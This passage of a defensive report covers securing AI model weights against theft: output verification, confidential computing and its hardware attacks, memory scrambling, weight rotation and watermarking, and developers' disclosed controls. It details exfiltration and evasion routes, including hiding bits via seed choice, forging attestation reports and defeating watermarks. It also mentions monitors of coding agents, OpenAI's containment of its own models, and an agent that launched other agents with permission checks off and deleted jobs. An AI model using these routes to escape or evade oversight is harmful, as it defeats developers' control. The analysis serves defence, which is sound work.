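All these limits hold only if answers are the only way out. An intruder could also send information through the timing of messages, for example, which a check of the text would not detect. Cankaya and colleagues designed a gateway to close such side channels. It rewrites the parts of network messages that could carry hidden data and releases messages on a fixed schedule. They intended it for international agreements, where the suspect is the data centre's own operator, but it would also restrict an intruder.

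Even then, some data could leak. If the gateway released messages every hundredth of a second over a fast link, the number of messages in each release could convey about 19 bits, or some 20 megabytes a day. At that rate, leaking a terabyte would take more than 130 years, but leaking a 32-byte key would take less than a fifth of a second. The order of messages to different customers could convey far more. The gateway would therefore also have to fix the number and order of messages on each connection. Cankaya and colleagues have simulated some of this in software but haven't yet built the device.

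The logs have to be complete and correct. If the compromised inference server wrote them, the intruder could log an honest answer and send the customer a different one, so the API server keeps the log instead. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues suggest storing a cryptographic fingerprint of every entry on several independent systems. An intruder who wanted to change an entry later would then have to change its fingerprint on every one of those systems. An intruder who also controlled the API server could still leave messages out of the log from the start. The gateway design avoids this by computing fingerprints of everything that passes through the cable.

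The verification server must also be uncompromised, and it gives a thief another target because it needs its own copy of the weights. It is easier to protect than an inference server because it doesn't need to answer customers quickly, and a developer can cut its outgoing traffic to little more than a verdict on each answer. The harder problem is that both servers may get their software from the same source. If an intruder altered the code before the developer installed it on both, their answers would match but be wrong. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues suggest using a version from before the intrusion as the reference. But the BRICKSTORM intruders stayed hidden for more than a year on average, so a developer may not know which version is clean.

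The paper is inconsistent about who may choose the seed. Its threat model lets outside attackers set it, while its appendix on trust assumptions says they must not be able to influence it. The appendix has to be right, because each seed leads to a different honest answer. A thief who can choose among 1,024 seeds can therefore convey 10 bits by the choice alone, and every token will pass the check. A trusted machine should assign the seeds and limit how often anyone can restart a request to get a new one.

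Finally, the experiments used ordinary token-by-token generation. Many services speed this up by having a small model draft several tokens for the large one to accept or reject. Some versions accept any draft token that is likely enough, which would give a thief more tokens to choose from unless the verification server also checked the drafts.

### Cost compared with general monitoring

The number of answers a developer has to check depends mainly on the share that contain hidden data rather than on total traffic. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues calculate that if 1% of answers contain hidden data, a random sample of 12,460 has a 99% chance of including at least 100 of them. For a service that sends 1 terabyte a day in 2-kilobyte answers, that sample is about 0.0025% of the day's 500 million answers.

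If a thief steals data more slowly, the developer has to check more answers to catch it. If only one answer in 100,000 contained hidden data, the developer would need to check about 12.5 million a day for the same result, or 2.5% of the total. Checking an answer takes a fifth to a third of the computing power of writing it, so this would add less than 1% to the computing power needed to run the model, at least for short prompts. Checking every answer before it leaves would add roughly 20% to 33% and delay the replies. Checking a random sample afterwards takes much less computing power but can't recover data that has already left.

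General monitoring uses little computing power but a lot of analysts' time, because attacks are rare and most alarms are false. Verification also produces false alarms. At one per 10,000 tokens and about 1,000 tokens per answer, the small sample would produce about 1,200 flagged tokens a day and the large one 1.2 million. Analysts couldn't investigate them one by one, so a developer needs a way to combine the evidence, such as the monitor by Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues. Verification's advantage over conventional anomaly detection is that the defender knows which token an honest server should have chosen and doesn't have to infer normal behaviour from past activity. But verification can't find an intruder who is still looking for the weights, so a developer would need general monitoring as well.

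The same system also finds faults, which may offset part of its cost. Anthropic once had a bug that went undetected for weeks and sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) used token scores to detect simulated bugs and wrong settings. They could also tell almost perfectly from 300 tokens whether a provider had secretly rounded a model's weights to 4 bits. The test became less sensitive when honest answers came from two kinds of chip. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, it then had trouble detecting a small change in how randomly the model chose its tokens. A large developer with mixed hardware could have the same trouble detecting a thief.

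The alternatives are less suitable for stopping weight theft. Karvonen and colleagues also developed compact fingerprints of the model's internal calculations, which detect 4-bit rounding from just two tokens. But the fingerprints show only that the model processed a text, not that it generated the words, so a thief could hide data in a text and then compute valid fingerprints for it. Cryptographic proofs of the calculation would be stronger in some respects, but one recent system needs about 44 minutes per token for a 7-billion-parameter model.

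A developer can also try to remove the rounding differences. Software that always adds numbers in the same order gives identical results on identical hardware. Cankaya and colleagues report that the Chinese company DeepSeek released such software for one of its largest models in April 2026, apparently with little loss of speed. If every honest run gave the same tokens, the text would have no room for hidden data once the seed was fixed. The developer would still need trustworthy logs and a verification server that used the same kind of chip or imitated its rounding exactly.

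## Experiments with protected hardware and altered weights

Checking a server's answers limits how fast a thief can send weights out but doesn't stop the thief from reading them. Chipmakers have tried to prevent this with hardware that shields a model while it runs. Some researchers have instead changed the weights, or their arrangement in memory, to make them harder to steal or a stolen copy easier to trace.

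### Why encrypted storage is not enough

Encryption protects weights in storage, but an accelerator needs them unencrypted to run the model, as Gu, Valdez and colleagues explain in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025). The weights stay in the accelerator's memory for as long as the service runs, so a thief who fails to read them can try again.

Published accounts disagree about whether Nvidia's newest chips encrypt their memory. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) write in *CloakLM* that even Hopper and Blackwell accelerators store weights unencrypted in memory, behind access controls, because encryption would slow every calculation too much. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), Hopper leaves this memory unencrypted but Blackwell encrypts it. The difference matters mainly if a thief can physically probe the memory. Even when the memory is encrypted, the chip has to decrypt the weights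 to use them, so software that controls the model can still reach them.

### How confidential computing works

Confidential computing runs the model in a protected virtual machine that even the server's administrators should be unable to read. Nvidia's accelerators have supported it since the Hopper generation. Gu and colleagues reconstructed the process from patents, open-source drivers and experiments, since Nvidia publishes few details. It goes roughly like this:

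1. The accelerator checks that Nvidia signed its firmware before running it. This is called secure boot.
2. The virtual machine and the accelerator agree on secret keys and use them to encrypt the data they exchange.
3. The accelerator blocks the rest of the server from its protected memory and from most of its controls.
4. The accelerator sends the virtual machine a signed report containing fingerprints of its firmware and settings. It signs with a key that derives from a secret burned into the chip at the factory.
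5. The virtual machine compares the fingerprints with Nvidia's reference values and checks that Nvidia hasn't revoked the chip's certificates. If everything matches, it can start work.

The last two steps are called attestation. A developer can set its key management system to withhold the weights' decryption key until a server passes attestation. An intruder who copied the encrypted files to an unapproved machine should then be unable to decrypt them.

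The accelerator can't provide this protection alone. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, state that the server also needs an Intel processor with TDX or an AMD processor with SEV. These features isolate the virtual machine from the rest of the server and encrypt its part of main memory.

The virtual machine handles the weights before they reach the accelerator and has full authority to configure it. Gu and colleagues therefore conclude that anyone who takes over the virtual machine also defeats the accelerator's protection. This is a serious gap for weight theft because the software that handles customer requests runs inside the virtual machine, so an intruder who exploits a flaw in that software has already bypassed this protection. Confidential computing is more useful against a dishonest cloud provider, or an intruder who controls the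 server's operating system but not the virtual machine.

Gu and colleagues tested some of the barriers on an H100, a Hopper accelerator, by trying to read every address in the area that holds its controls. In normal mode, 7.94% of the addresses returned a nonzero value. In protected mode, only 1,042 addresses (0.02%) did, but Nvidia hasn't documented what all of these do.

The researchers also examined six routes that data takes between the virtual machine and the accelerator. Commands were encrypted, but some of the labels attached to them were not, so an intruder on the host could follow the commands' progress and might be able to repeat or reorder them. The timing of some transfers also revealed their size. None of these leaks exposed any weights, but the researchers couldn't assess one of the routes because it depends on Nvidia's closed software. Their server also supported the protected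 mode with only one accelerator at a time, while a leading model needs many.

Performance overhead was once a strong argument against confidential computing, but on current chips it depends mostly on the software. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same workloads with the protection on and off, on a server with eight B200 accelerators.

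| Workload | Loss of speed |
|---|---|
| Model with 229 billion parameters on four accelerators | about 1.5% |
| The same model on eight accelerators | about 3% |
| Badly configured inference software | 30% to 40% |
| Training on eight accelerators | 10% to 13% |

Each command to the accelerator took about 12 microseconds longer with the protection on. In a test program that sent its 181 commands one by one, a step took 2.41 times as long as without protection. When the program bundled the commands into one, the step took 1.04 times as long. Both researchers work for Confidential.ai, so they have an interest in reporting a small slowdown, but they describe their set-up in enough detail for others to repeat the test. They measured only speed and assumed the protection was secure.

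The experiments also used a single server. Jain and colleagues point out that the protection doesn't cover ordinary network links between racks, and that one unprotected machine in a group is enough to expose the model. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises protection for a whole rack with its newer Vera Rubin NVL72 system. A developer whose model fits in one rack would have a much simpler task than one whose model needs several.

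### Attacks on the processor's protection

Since 2025, researchers have repeatedly broken the part of confidential computing that depends on the server's processor. The best-known attacks place a small circuit board between the processor and its memory. KU Leuven describes one, Battering RAM, which its researchers developed with the University of Birmingham. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) presents another, which also works on servers with newer DDR5 memory. Tom's Hardware reports a third attack, Fabricked, which uses altered startup firmware instead of a circuit board.

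| Attack | Access needed | Equipment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Limited physical access to the motherboard | Under €50 | Access to protected memory on Intel and AMD servers |
| TEE.fail | Physical access and control of the operating system | Under $1,000 | Theft of secret keys, including one that signs attestation reports |
| Fabricked | Control of the motherboard's startup firmware | No added device | Access to protected memory and forged reports on AMD servers |

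TEE.fail exploits the way current server processors encrypt memory. If a processor writes the same data to the same place twice, the encrypted data is identical, so someone who watches the memory traffic can recognise repeated values without knowing the key. Chuang and colleagues used this to extract an attestation key from a fully updated Intel machine. With that key, they could make an unprotected machine pass as a protected one. They could also present an accelerator report from a different computer as their own, because Nvidia's reports aren't tied to a particular virtual machine (Goodin, 2025, *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*).

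The researchers did not steal model weights, and the circuit board reads the processor's memory, not the accelerator's. The forged reports are probably the greater danger to a developer. If the developer's key management system accepted any valid report, a thief might extract an attestation key from a machine they had bought, then use it to forge a report and request the key to the weights. They would still need a copy of the encrypted weights and a connection to the key management system, but they wouldn't have to enter the data centre.

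A developer can close this route fairly easily. Chuang and colleagues suggest keeping a list of individual processors known to be in secure places and sending secrets only to those machines. They developed the idea for blockchain networks that strangers can join, but it suits an AI company better because the company or its cloud provider knows which machines it runs.

An attack on a server inside the data centre is harder to rule out. According to Goodin, TEE.fail takes about three minutes, and one version of the equipment fits in a briefcase. The equipment's price is within the $1,000 budget of RAND's weakest class of attacker, but such an attacker would rarely get near the server. KU Leuven names maintenance staff and large-scale government surveillance as possible ways in. Goodin considers physical security at the big cloud providers very robust, but says it's unclear whether a government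 could order a provider to attack its own servers.

The chipmakers have mostly replied that they never promised to stop physical attacks. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel repeats that such attacks are out of scope. In an earlier reply, Intel (2025) recommended an integrity-checking mode on newer processors, which helps against attacks like Battering RAM. It told Goodin that more complete protection would significantly raise the cost of running servers. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says it plans no fix. However, AMD did issue updates for a different flaw that also required physical access. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists updates from December 2025, about five weeks after its reply to TEE.fail. Nvidia told Goodin that physical controls, together with the processor's protections, reduce the risk to its accelerators.

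Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't repair the encryption on existing processors with an update. Developers will therefore have to rely on guards and locked racks until new chips arrive, which helps explain why the SL5 draft calls for accelerators that resist tampering and don't depend on the host. Fabricked is harder for AMD to dismiss, because AMD treats the startup firmware as untrusted in its own threat model. An intruder who reached that firmware over a management network might not need to enter the building.

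### Scrambling the layout of weights in memory

CloakLM is a software defence against thieves who can copy an accelerator's memory or tap the link that carries weights into it, but don't control the server. Such a thief gets raw bytes without the records that show which weights are where, but usually doesn't need those records because common AI software stores weights in long, orderly blocks. The thief can use the order and size of the blocks to work out where each layer begins and ends.

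CloakLM removes this order by loading the layers in a random sequence, so traffic on the link no longer follows the model's structure. It also scatters the weights across memory in 2-megabyte pages, which it can reshuffle while the model runs. The server keeps a map of the pages, so the model's calculations don't change. Finally, CloakLM fills the link's spare capacity with harmless traffic, which slows anyone using that capacity to copy the memory.

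Jain and colleagues tested CloakLM against two published attacks, one that copies the accelerator's memory and one that taps the link. They lacked the hardware for the second, so they simulated the traffic.

| Measurement | Ordinary server | With CloakLM |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Llama 3.1 8B stored in adjacent pages | 91% | 2% |
| Most that the attack could rebuild from a memory copy in about eight hours | 11 gigabytes | about 64 megabytes |
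| Accuracy of a small yes-or-no classifier rebuilt from the link | about 90% | about 50%, as good as guessing |
| Time to copy 48 gigabytes over the link | 45 seconds | more than 8 minutes |

The protection adds little delay. Reshuffling the pages once every 1,500 steps did not slow the server's answers, but reshuffling more often did. The harmless traffic added 9 seconds to the start-up time of a model with 8 billion parameters and 36 seconds for one with 30 billion. Nobody has published a test on a model close to the size of Kimi K3.

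The experiments provide less evidence about how well CloakLM would resist a thief who knows it is there. The memory attack tried different orders of blocks until the model gave a known correct answer. At 16 bits per parameter, Llama 3.1 8B fills about 7,600 pages, which is far too many for that method. But a thief might not need to try every order. Each page still contains about a million unaltered weights, and statistical patterns in them might show which pages are neighbours. Jain and colleagues didn't test whether this would work. They acknowledge that determined thieves may get around the scrambling, and say they want to make theft harder, not impossible.

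CloakLM also assumes that nobody has compromised the server's operating system or the software that serves the model. It does not protect against an intruder who controls the inference server, as in the theft calculations of Brown and colleagues, because that intruder can read the map along with the weights.

### Training weights to resist compression

In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown and colleagues test three changes to a model's weights intended to make theft harder, even for an intruder with full control of the server. The first is meant to counter their own finding that a thief can greatly compress a model before sending it out.

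Compression works by exploiting patterns. If two rows in a table of weights tend to rise and fall together, a thief can save space by storing what they have in common only once. Brown and colleagues therefore trained a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters on another 100 million tokens, and added a penalty for such patterns:

penalty = sum of (covariance of row i and row j)², over all pairs of different rows

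Covariance measures how strongly two rows vary together. A low penalty means the rows look more like unrelated random numbers, which are hard to compress.

The training made the file a thief would have to send out only 3% to 10% larger. In the researchers' example of a theft that takes 187.5 days, a 10% larger file would add 19 days and lower the chance of success from 83% to 81%. A developer could get slightly more delay by cutting its upload limit by a tenth. The measurement covers only the error in the compressed weights, so it doesn't show whether the thief would end up with a worse model after repairing the damage with further training.

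### Rotating the weights

The researcher Buck Shlegeris proposed the second change in 2023 to counter slow thefts. The developer regularly replaces the weights with different numbers that produce exactly the same answers, so a thief who steals the model piece by piece ends up with pieces that don't fit together.

This is possible because some parts of a model depend only on the product of two tables. Suppose two weights must multiply to 12. The developer could use 3 and 4 on Monday, then 6 and 2 on Tuesday. A thief who took the first weight on Monday and the second on Tuesday would have 3 and 2, which multiply to 6.

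Brown and colleagues apply the same idea to two tables, Q and K, in the part of the model that relates words to each other. The developer picks a table O that has an inverse and calculates

Q′ = (O⁻¹)ᵀQ and K′ = OK

where ᵀ means swapping rows and columns. The model uses only the product QᵀK, which stays the same:

Q′ᵀK′ = QᵀO⁻¹OK = QᵀK

A thief can use this constant product to undo the rotation. In the example with 12, the thief could replace both numbers in each day's pair with √12, so that Monday's pieces match Tuesday's. The singular value decomposition, a standard way to factor a table, does much the same for whole tables. The thief must read both tables before the next rotation, which an intruder who controls the server can do.

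Brown and colleagues' version aligns the tables but leaves traces of the rotation, so the thief still has to do some training to get a working model. They tested this on a single layer by inserting it into a smaller Qwen2.5 model, and the layer worked again after a few dozen training steps. Training went much worse when they tried to recover all the layers at once. This is only weak evidence that rotation protects a whole model, because they also describe a layer-by-layer recovery method that they didn't test on the full model.

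They also tried adding noise to the weights. This increased the error in the thief's decomposition by nearly 50% and lowered the model's score on the MMLU exam by 6%, but they expect a skilled thief to filter the noise out. A thief could get around rotation more simply by saving one complete copy on the server and sending it out slowly. In their example, a copy of the model compressed to 1/32 of its size would take up about 113 gigabytes. The developer might notice a file that large, but only if someone was looking for it.

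### Marking the weights

The third change is a forensic watermark, a message hidden in the weights that records where and when a particular copy was in use. It doesn't make theft harder. Brown and colleagues use a 128-bit message, which is more than enough for a date, a data centre and a server.

The developer adds the mark by picking many weights in one layer at random and moving each slightly up or down, following a secret pattern. To read the mark, the developer adds up the same weights with the pattern's plus and minus signs, once for each bit of the message. The ordinary values mostly cancel out, while the small changes add up. Brown and colleagues made the changes large enough that the signal for each bit is about six times the typical remainder from the ordinary values. They also added an error-correcting code so the message survives if a few bits flip.

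The mark takes a tenth of a second to calculate on one accelerator, so a developer could give every server a new one each time it loads the model. Brown and colleagues adjusted the mark's changes to the weights to affect the model's performance as little as possible. They then trained the marked model on 1.2 million more tokens, as a thief might do to adapt it. This changed fewer than 3% of the raw bits, and the researchers recovered the whole message. The safety margin may be smaller than this suggests, because a code of this type is guaranteed to correct only about seven wrong bits in 511, or 1.4%.

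They did not test whether a thief could remove the mark on purpose. They also do not report testing the mark against the kind of theft described in the rest of their paper, in which the thief compresses the weights heavily and then repairs them. Either step might damage the mark. For the smaller Qwen2 model, the repair took 1 billion tokens, about 800 times as many as the watermark test used.

A thief could also use the trick behind rotation to hide a watermark. Reordering the units within a layer moves the marked weights to new positions without changing the model's answers. The developer could probably use the original model to match the units up again, but this would be harder if the thief had also retrained the stolen model. Until somebody tests such attacks, a missing watermark won't prove that a model is not stolen.

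### After a theft

A company can't revoke stolen weights the way it can reset a stolen password, because the thief's copy of the model runs without contacting its owner. Changing encryption keys doesn't help if the thief has already copied an encrypted checkpoint and its key, since the old key still decrypts that copy. The developer can remove the intruder and protect its next model, but the stolen one will lose its value only as better models appear.

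A watermark is most useful to the developer's own investigators. A leaked copy doesn't otherwise show which of thousands of servers it came from, but a watermark identifies the machine and date, so they can check the matching logs if the company still has them. If the theft took months and the server changed its mark regularly, different layers might even have marks from different dates, which would show how long the theft lasted.

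Separate marks also help when several organisations hold the same model. Mistral traced the leak of its model to an employee of a customer, and a mark in each customer's copy could quickly show whose copy had leaked and clear the other customers. Police and courts could use the mark as evidence that a rival's model is a stolen copy, although the rival's lawyers would probably question the method's reliability. A website that hosts models could check an upload for the mark with the developer's help and remove a stolen model, but people who had already downloaded it would keep their copies.

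All of these uses require someone to obtain the stolen weights, because this kind of mark doesn't show up in a model's answers. Obtaining them is realistic if the thief posts the model online or sells it, or if a court orders a company to hand over its files. If an intelligence service runs the model only in its own data centres, the developer has nothing to examine.

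## What AI developers report having deployed

Outsiders learn how developers protect their weights mostly from the developers themselves, who choose what to publish and have good security reasons to withhold details. Readers also can't tell from a list of controls how well the controls work or how many exceptions staff have made.

### Anthropic's measures of May 2025

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the controls introduced with its Claude Opus 4 model. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is a level on Anthropic's own scale, not RAND's. It applies to models that could significantly help people with basic technical training obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic adopted the level as a precaution, without having established that Opus 4 was that capable. The company aimed to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts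 at stealing model weights".

"Most attackers" leaves out advanced persistent threats, which Anthropic names among the exclusions.

| Within the scope of ASL-3 | Outside it |
|---|---|
| Activist hackers, criminal groups and terrorists | APT-level attackers |
| Corporate espionage teams | States that target Anthropic specifically |
| State-sponsored attacks that aren't aimed at anyone in particular | About ten non-state groups with state-level resources |
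| "Basic" insiders, who can't reach the systems that process weights | "Sophisticated" insiders, who have or can request access to those systems, and insiders working for a state |

Anthropic excluded the strongest attackers because its tests suggested the model wouldn't add much to the harm they could already do. That makes sense for weapons, since a state able to steal the model probably has its own weapons experts. It doesn't cover a state that wants to use the model to compete with Anthropic or to find software flaws.

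The standard excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" until 14 May 2025, when the exclusion was broadened, according to Anthropic's record of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). RAND's third class of attacker includes insiders with real access, so ASL-3 is less demanding than RAND's SL3 on this point.

ASL-3 added more than 100 controls to those the company already had. The one that most directly protects the weights is two-party authorisation. An employee who needs access has to use a physical security key, give a justification and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. An intruder who has taken over one account therefore has to take over another or deceive a colleague into approving the request.

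Anthropic allows only approved programs to run on staff computers. It expects this, together with the monitoring software on each machine, to stop less sophisticated malware. An intruder who lives off the land, using administration tools already on the machine, would have less trouble because those tools are likely to be approved. Anthropic also requires changes to code that affects weights or security systems to be cryptographically signed, and some changes need extra reviews. Each critical part of that code must have a designated team. Claude helps review routine changes.

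Anthropic describes many of these controls as best practice borrowed from other security-conscious organisations. It calls only the upload limit "more unique to the goal of protecting model weights". In May 2025 the limit was preliminary. The company expected that "over time" it would become low enough to make an undetected theft very difficult, which implies that it wasn't yet. Anthropic didn't give a figure for the limit, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take. It reported that setting the limit immediately improved detection, because staff had to find out how data was leaving their systems. Anthropic also sees the limit as preparation for a future in which it may have to keep weights on a network with no outside connection.

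Other measures follow general security advice closely. Anthropic had 5.2% of its employees working on security or related tasks, just within its target of 5% to 10%. It used decoys, and in October 2024 it planned to include fake model weights among them. It also listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" as unfinished work. Some staff or systems were evidently exempt from some controls, but the company didn't say which.

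### What Anthropic changed in 2026

In its *Risk Report* of February 2026, Anthropic lists ten notable controls on weights. Several were familiar from the year before, including the upload limit and two-party approval. Three others deal with stolen cloud credentials and stray copies:

- Technical rules stop anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside the company's security perimeter.
- Privileged cloud accounts have to sign in again every hour.
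- Sensitive systems reject requests from outside approved network locations, even with valid credentials.

The last of these would hinder a thief who steals a password and tries it from a rented server. It would help less against someone who has first joined the private network, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face with stolen VPN credentials.

None of the ten entries includes a test result. The same report does give detection rates for a different safeguard, an AI supervisor that looks for misbehaviour by Anthropic's own coding agents. For example, the supervisor caught 91% of 187 artificial examples of subtle attacks. Anthropic could presumably publish similar results for weight theft, such as how far its hired attackers got, without revealing the weaknesses they used.

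In February, Anthropic still excluded nation-state attackers and sophisticated insiders because stopping them would take investments "beyond what we've currently achieved", and it kept this position in August. A security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), adds that in Anthropic's view no other leading developer can stop such attackers either. The August report repeats the ten controls, but Anthropic blacked out caveats on six of them without identifying which six, so readers can't tell whether the upload limit has a caveat.

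Anthropic expects protecting its model weights to get harder, because it keeps adding computing power from providers whose security varies and because better models help attackers faster than they help defenders. It also argues that checking customers more strictly and making distillation more difficult will make theft more tempting, since stealing the weights becomes easier relative to other ways of getting a model without safeguards.

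The commentator Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that ASL-3 is no longer good enough. The August report revealed an unreleased model whose theft Zvi thinks would be extremely bad, yet Anthropic still treated states as out of scope. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives this objection some support, because it shows the company was preparing for attackers that its formal standard didn't require it to stop. It reports that by early April Anthropic's security team had concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences, and that its Mythos model was "capable enough to be a target for well-resourced attackers".

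Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new features until teams had met set criteria. It reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold weights, and set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. This block could protect a training cluster better than a limit on upload speed, because an intruder has to find or create an exception before sending anything. Inference servers need exceptions to answer customers, so they still depend on the upload limit.

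An incident in the August report shows that Anthropic's monitoring did not cover all internal AI use. One employee, whose use was not monitored at all, gave an agent a loosely defined task on a cluster that held highly sensitive material. Old instructions caused the agent to start other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out because of the deletions; a thief copying files would not have drawn attention in this way. Anthropic believes the agent made an honest mistake, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. It has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks. At the end of August, it reported that its monitoring covered most internal use of agents based on its leading models.

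### A weaker promise about state attackers

Despite these improvements, Anthropic weakened its formal security commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) promised at least ASL-4 security, which would protect against state-level thieves, for any model that could dramatically speed up AI development. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, instead recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for the whole industry. Anthropic's own plan at the corresponding threshold includes ambitious security research projects and central logs of all critical development work, but no promise to reach SL4.

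Anthropic argues that one developer can't make the world safe alone. It says that if it stopped to build state-proof security while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protection would set the pace of AI development. It has made separate commitments that apply if it can be confident its competitors are also following the recommendations. The argument is reasonable about pausing research but less convincing about theft. A state that stole Claude would have the model however well other companies protected theirs, although it would have less reason to try if it could steal an equally good model from a less secure competitor. Anthropic's older promise was also easier for outsiders to check.

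### The dispute over cloud providers

Customers can use Claude directly from Anthropic or through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Copies of the weights therefore run in the data centres of three companies that also develop their own AI models.

In late 2025, a critic argued publicly that this put Anthropic in breach of ASL-3. Under that standard, Anthropic promises protection against corporate espionage teams, but a senior executive at a cloud company could give such a team almost unlimited physical access to the servers. The critic reasoned that a competent team could then read the weights from a running machine. The critic put the chance that any of the three companies would think an attempt worth the risk within a year at only about 6%, but objected that Anthropic had promised protection it couldn't deliver.

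Anthropic's deputy security chief replied that ASL-3 applies to every environment where the company runs its models, including cloud environments, and that it had made no exceptions. He couldn't discuss particular partners. In 2025 the company had listed its requirements for these partners, including access approval, audit logs and protection against their own insiders. He and a colleague also pointed to the May 2025 change that removed sophisticated insiders from ASL-3's scope. They interpret "insiders" to include people at a cloud company who have access to the weights.

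The critic answered that most readers would take "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own staff. The policy supports this reading, because it defines insiders in a footnote to the words "internal employees". The colleague said he had taken sophisticated insiders to mean people with authorised access to the weights, and couldn't say why the footnote refers to access to the systems that process them. On his reading, a cloud technician who can reach a server but has no authority over the weights would not be a sophisticated insider, so the promise would still cover an espionage team that used that technician.

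Whether the promise holds then depends on the hardware. Another participant in the dispute pointed out that Amazon designed its Nitro servers so that even its most privileged staff can't read customers' data, and that the security firm NCC Group had examined the design and found no gaps. The critic replied that attackers with unlimited physical access have a long record of defeating such protections. Attacks like TEE.fail make the reply plausible for Intel and AMD processors.

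Outsiders can't easily settle this argument because the relevant evidence is in confidential contracts and server designs. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic still listed corporate spies among the attackers it aims to stop and kept much the same definition of sophisticated insiders, but it didn't state which group a cloud provider's staff belong to.

### What OpenAI has disclosed

OpenAI has described its general defences more briefly. It relies on "access controls, infrastructure hardening, egress controls and monitoring", according to the news report *OpenAI Warns Its New Models Pose High Security Risk*. Egress controls restrict outgoing data, as Anthropic's upload limit does, but the phrase could equally refer to a list of permitted destinations.

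OpenAI's later disclosures are mostly about stopping its own models from escaping. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* reports that OpenAI introduced stricter isolation and continuous monitoring for its research in August 2026, after the intrusion at Hugging Face and tests of its upcoming Astra model. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that a security alarm is false, OpenAI halts the process that triggered it, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) adds that frontier training now runs without live internet access, that OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment, and that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of being ordered to.

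These measures would also hinder weight theft. An intruder in a training cluster with no live internet connection has to find another way to get the weights out, such as a management network or a physical disk. The 30-minute rule would help most when a theft sets off an alarm early. At 1 terabyte a day, a thief could send about 21 gigabytes in half an hour, little more than 1% of a file the size of Kimi K3's.

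However, the rule might not have prevented the failure that led to it, because the staff who traced the 27 June alarm to a test could still have declared it false well within half an hour. Isolating training doesn't protect inference servers either.

### Outside assessments and other developers

Few outsiders have examined how well any developer protects its weights. Anthropic holds certificates such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001, which require audits, and hires specialists to attack its systems. It reported in 2025 that earlier audits had led to important suggestions for the design of its ASL-3 controls, but published neither the audits nor the suggestions. The Foundation for American Innovation found that the standards behind these certificates weren't written with AI training clusters in mind.

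METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the automated research part of Anthropic's February report but not the appendix on weight security (METR, 2026). A METR staff member also spent three weeks trying to defeat the monitoring of Anthropic's AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. This is probably the most informative kind of outside check, because the tester tried to beat the control instead of reading a description of it.

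The essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* places leading AI companies at roughly RAND's SL3, which should stop crime syndicates and insiders but not states. Anthropic describes its own security similarly but claims less protection against insiders. The essay's rating is one commentator's estimate, not the result of an inspection.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the written safety policies of twelve companies, including Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, against 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%. The scores cover many subjects besides protection against model theft, so they can't be used to rank the companies' security.

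The study found that most companies' policies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions, and tend to promise to develop protections instead of specifying them in advance. Several companies measure their risk relative to competitors, which Stelling and colleagues warn could let standards slip across the industry. They also caution that a written commitment may not reflect what a company does. A company's security could therefore be better or worse than its policy suggests.

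| Developer | Attackers in view | Conventional measures | Measures more specific to weights | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Criminals, corporate spies, basic insiders, untargeted state attacks | Two-party approval, approved software only, hardware keys, segmentation, monitoring | Upload limits; a block on storing weights outside the security perimeter | Certification audits, hired attackers, METR's test of agent monitoring |
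| OpenAI | Mainly its own models, in the measures of August to November 2026 | Access controls, hardening, monitoring, halting after 30 minutes | Controls on outgoing data; frontier training without live internet access | A public framework for Californian and EU rules |
| Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI | Depends on each company's policy | Stelling and colleagues scored promises, not deployed controls | Likewise | The scores themselves |

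### Legal duties

Until recently, a developer could drop a security promise without legal consequences, but two sets of rules have begun to change that. One of them, California's SB 53, requires large developers of leading models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally. The framework must cover how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfers. Stelling and colleagues report that a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though what would count as a violation remains unclear.

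The EU's AI Act puts obligations on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, meaning risks large enough to affect society as a whole. A provider can show that it complies by signing a code of practice and giving its framework to the EU's AI Office. The code asks signatories to state which attackers their security is meant to stop, which must include insiders and non-state outsiders. METR (2025) has published a free template for such a framework, with a section on security measures.

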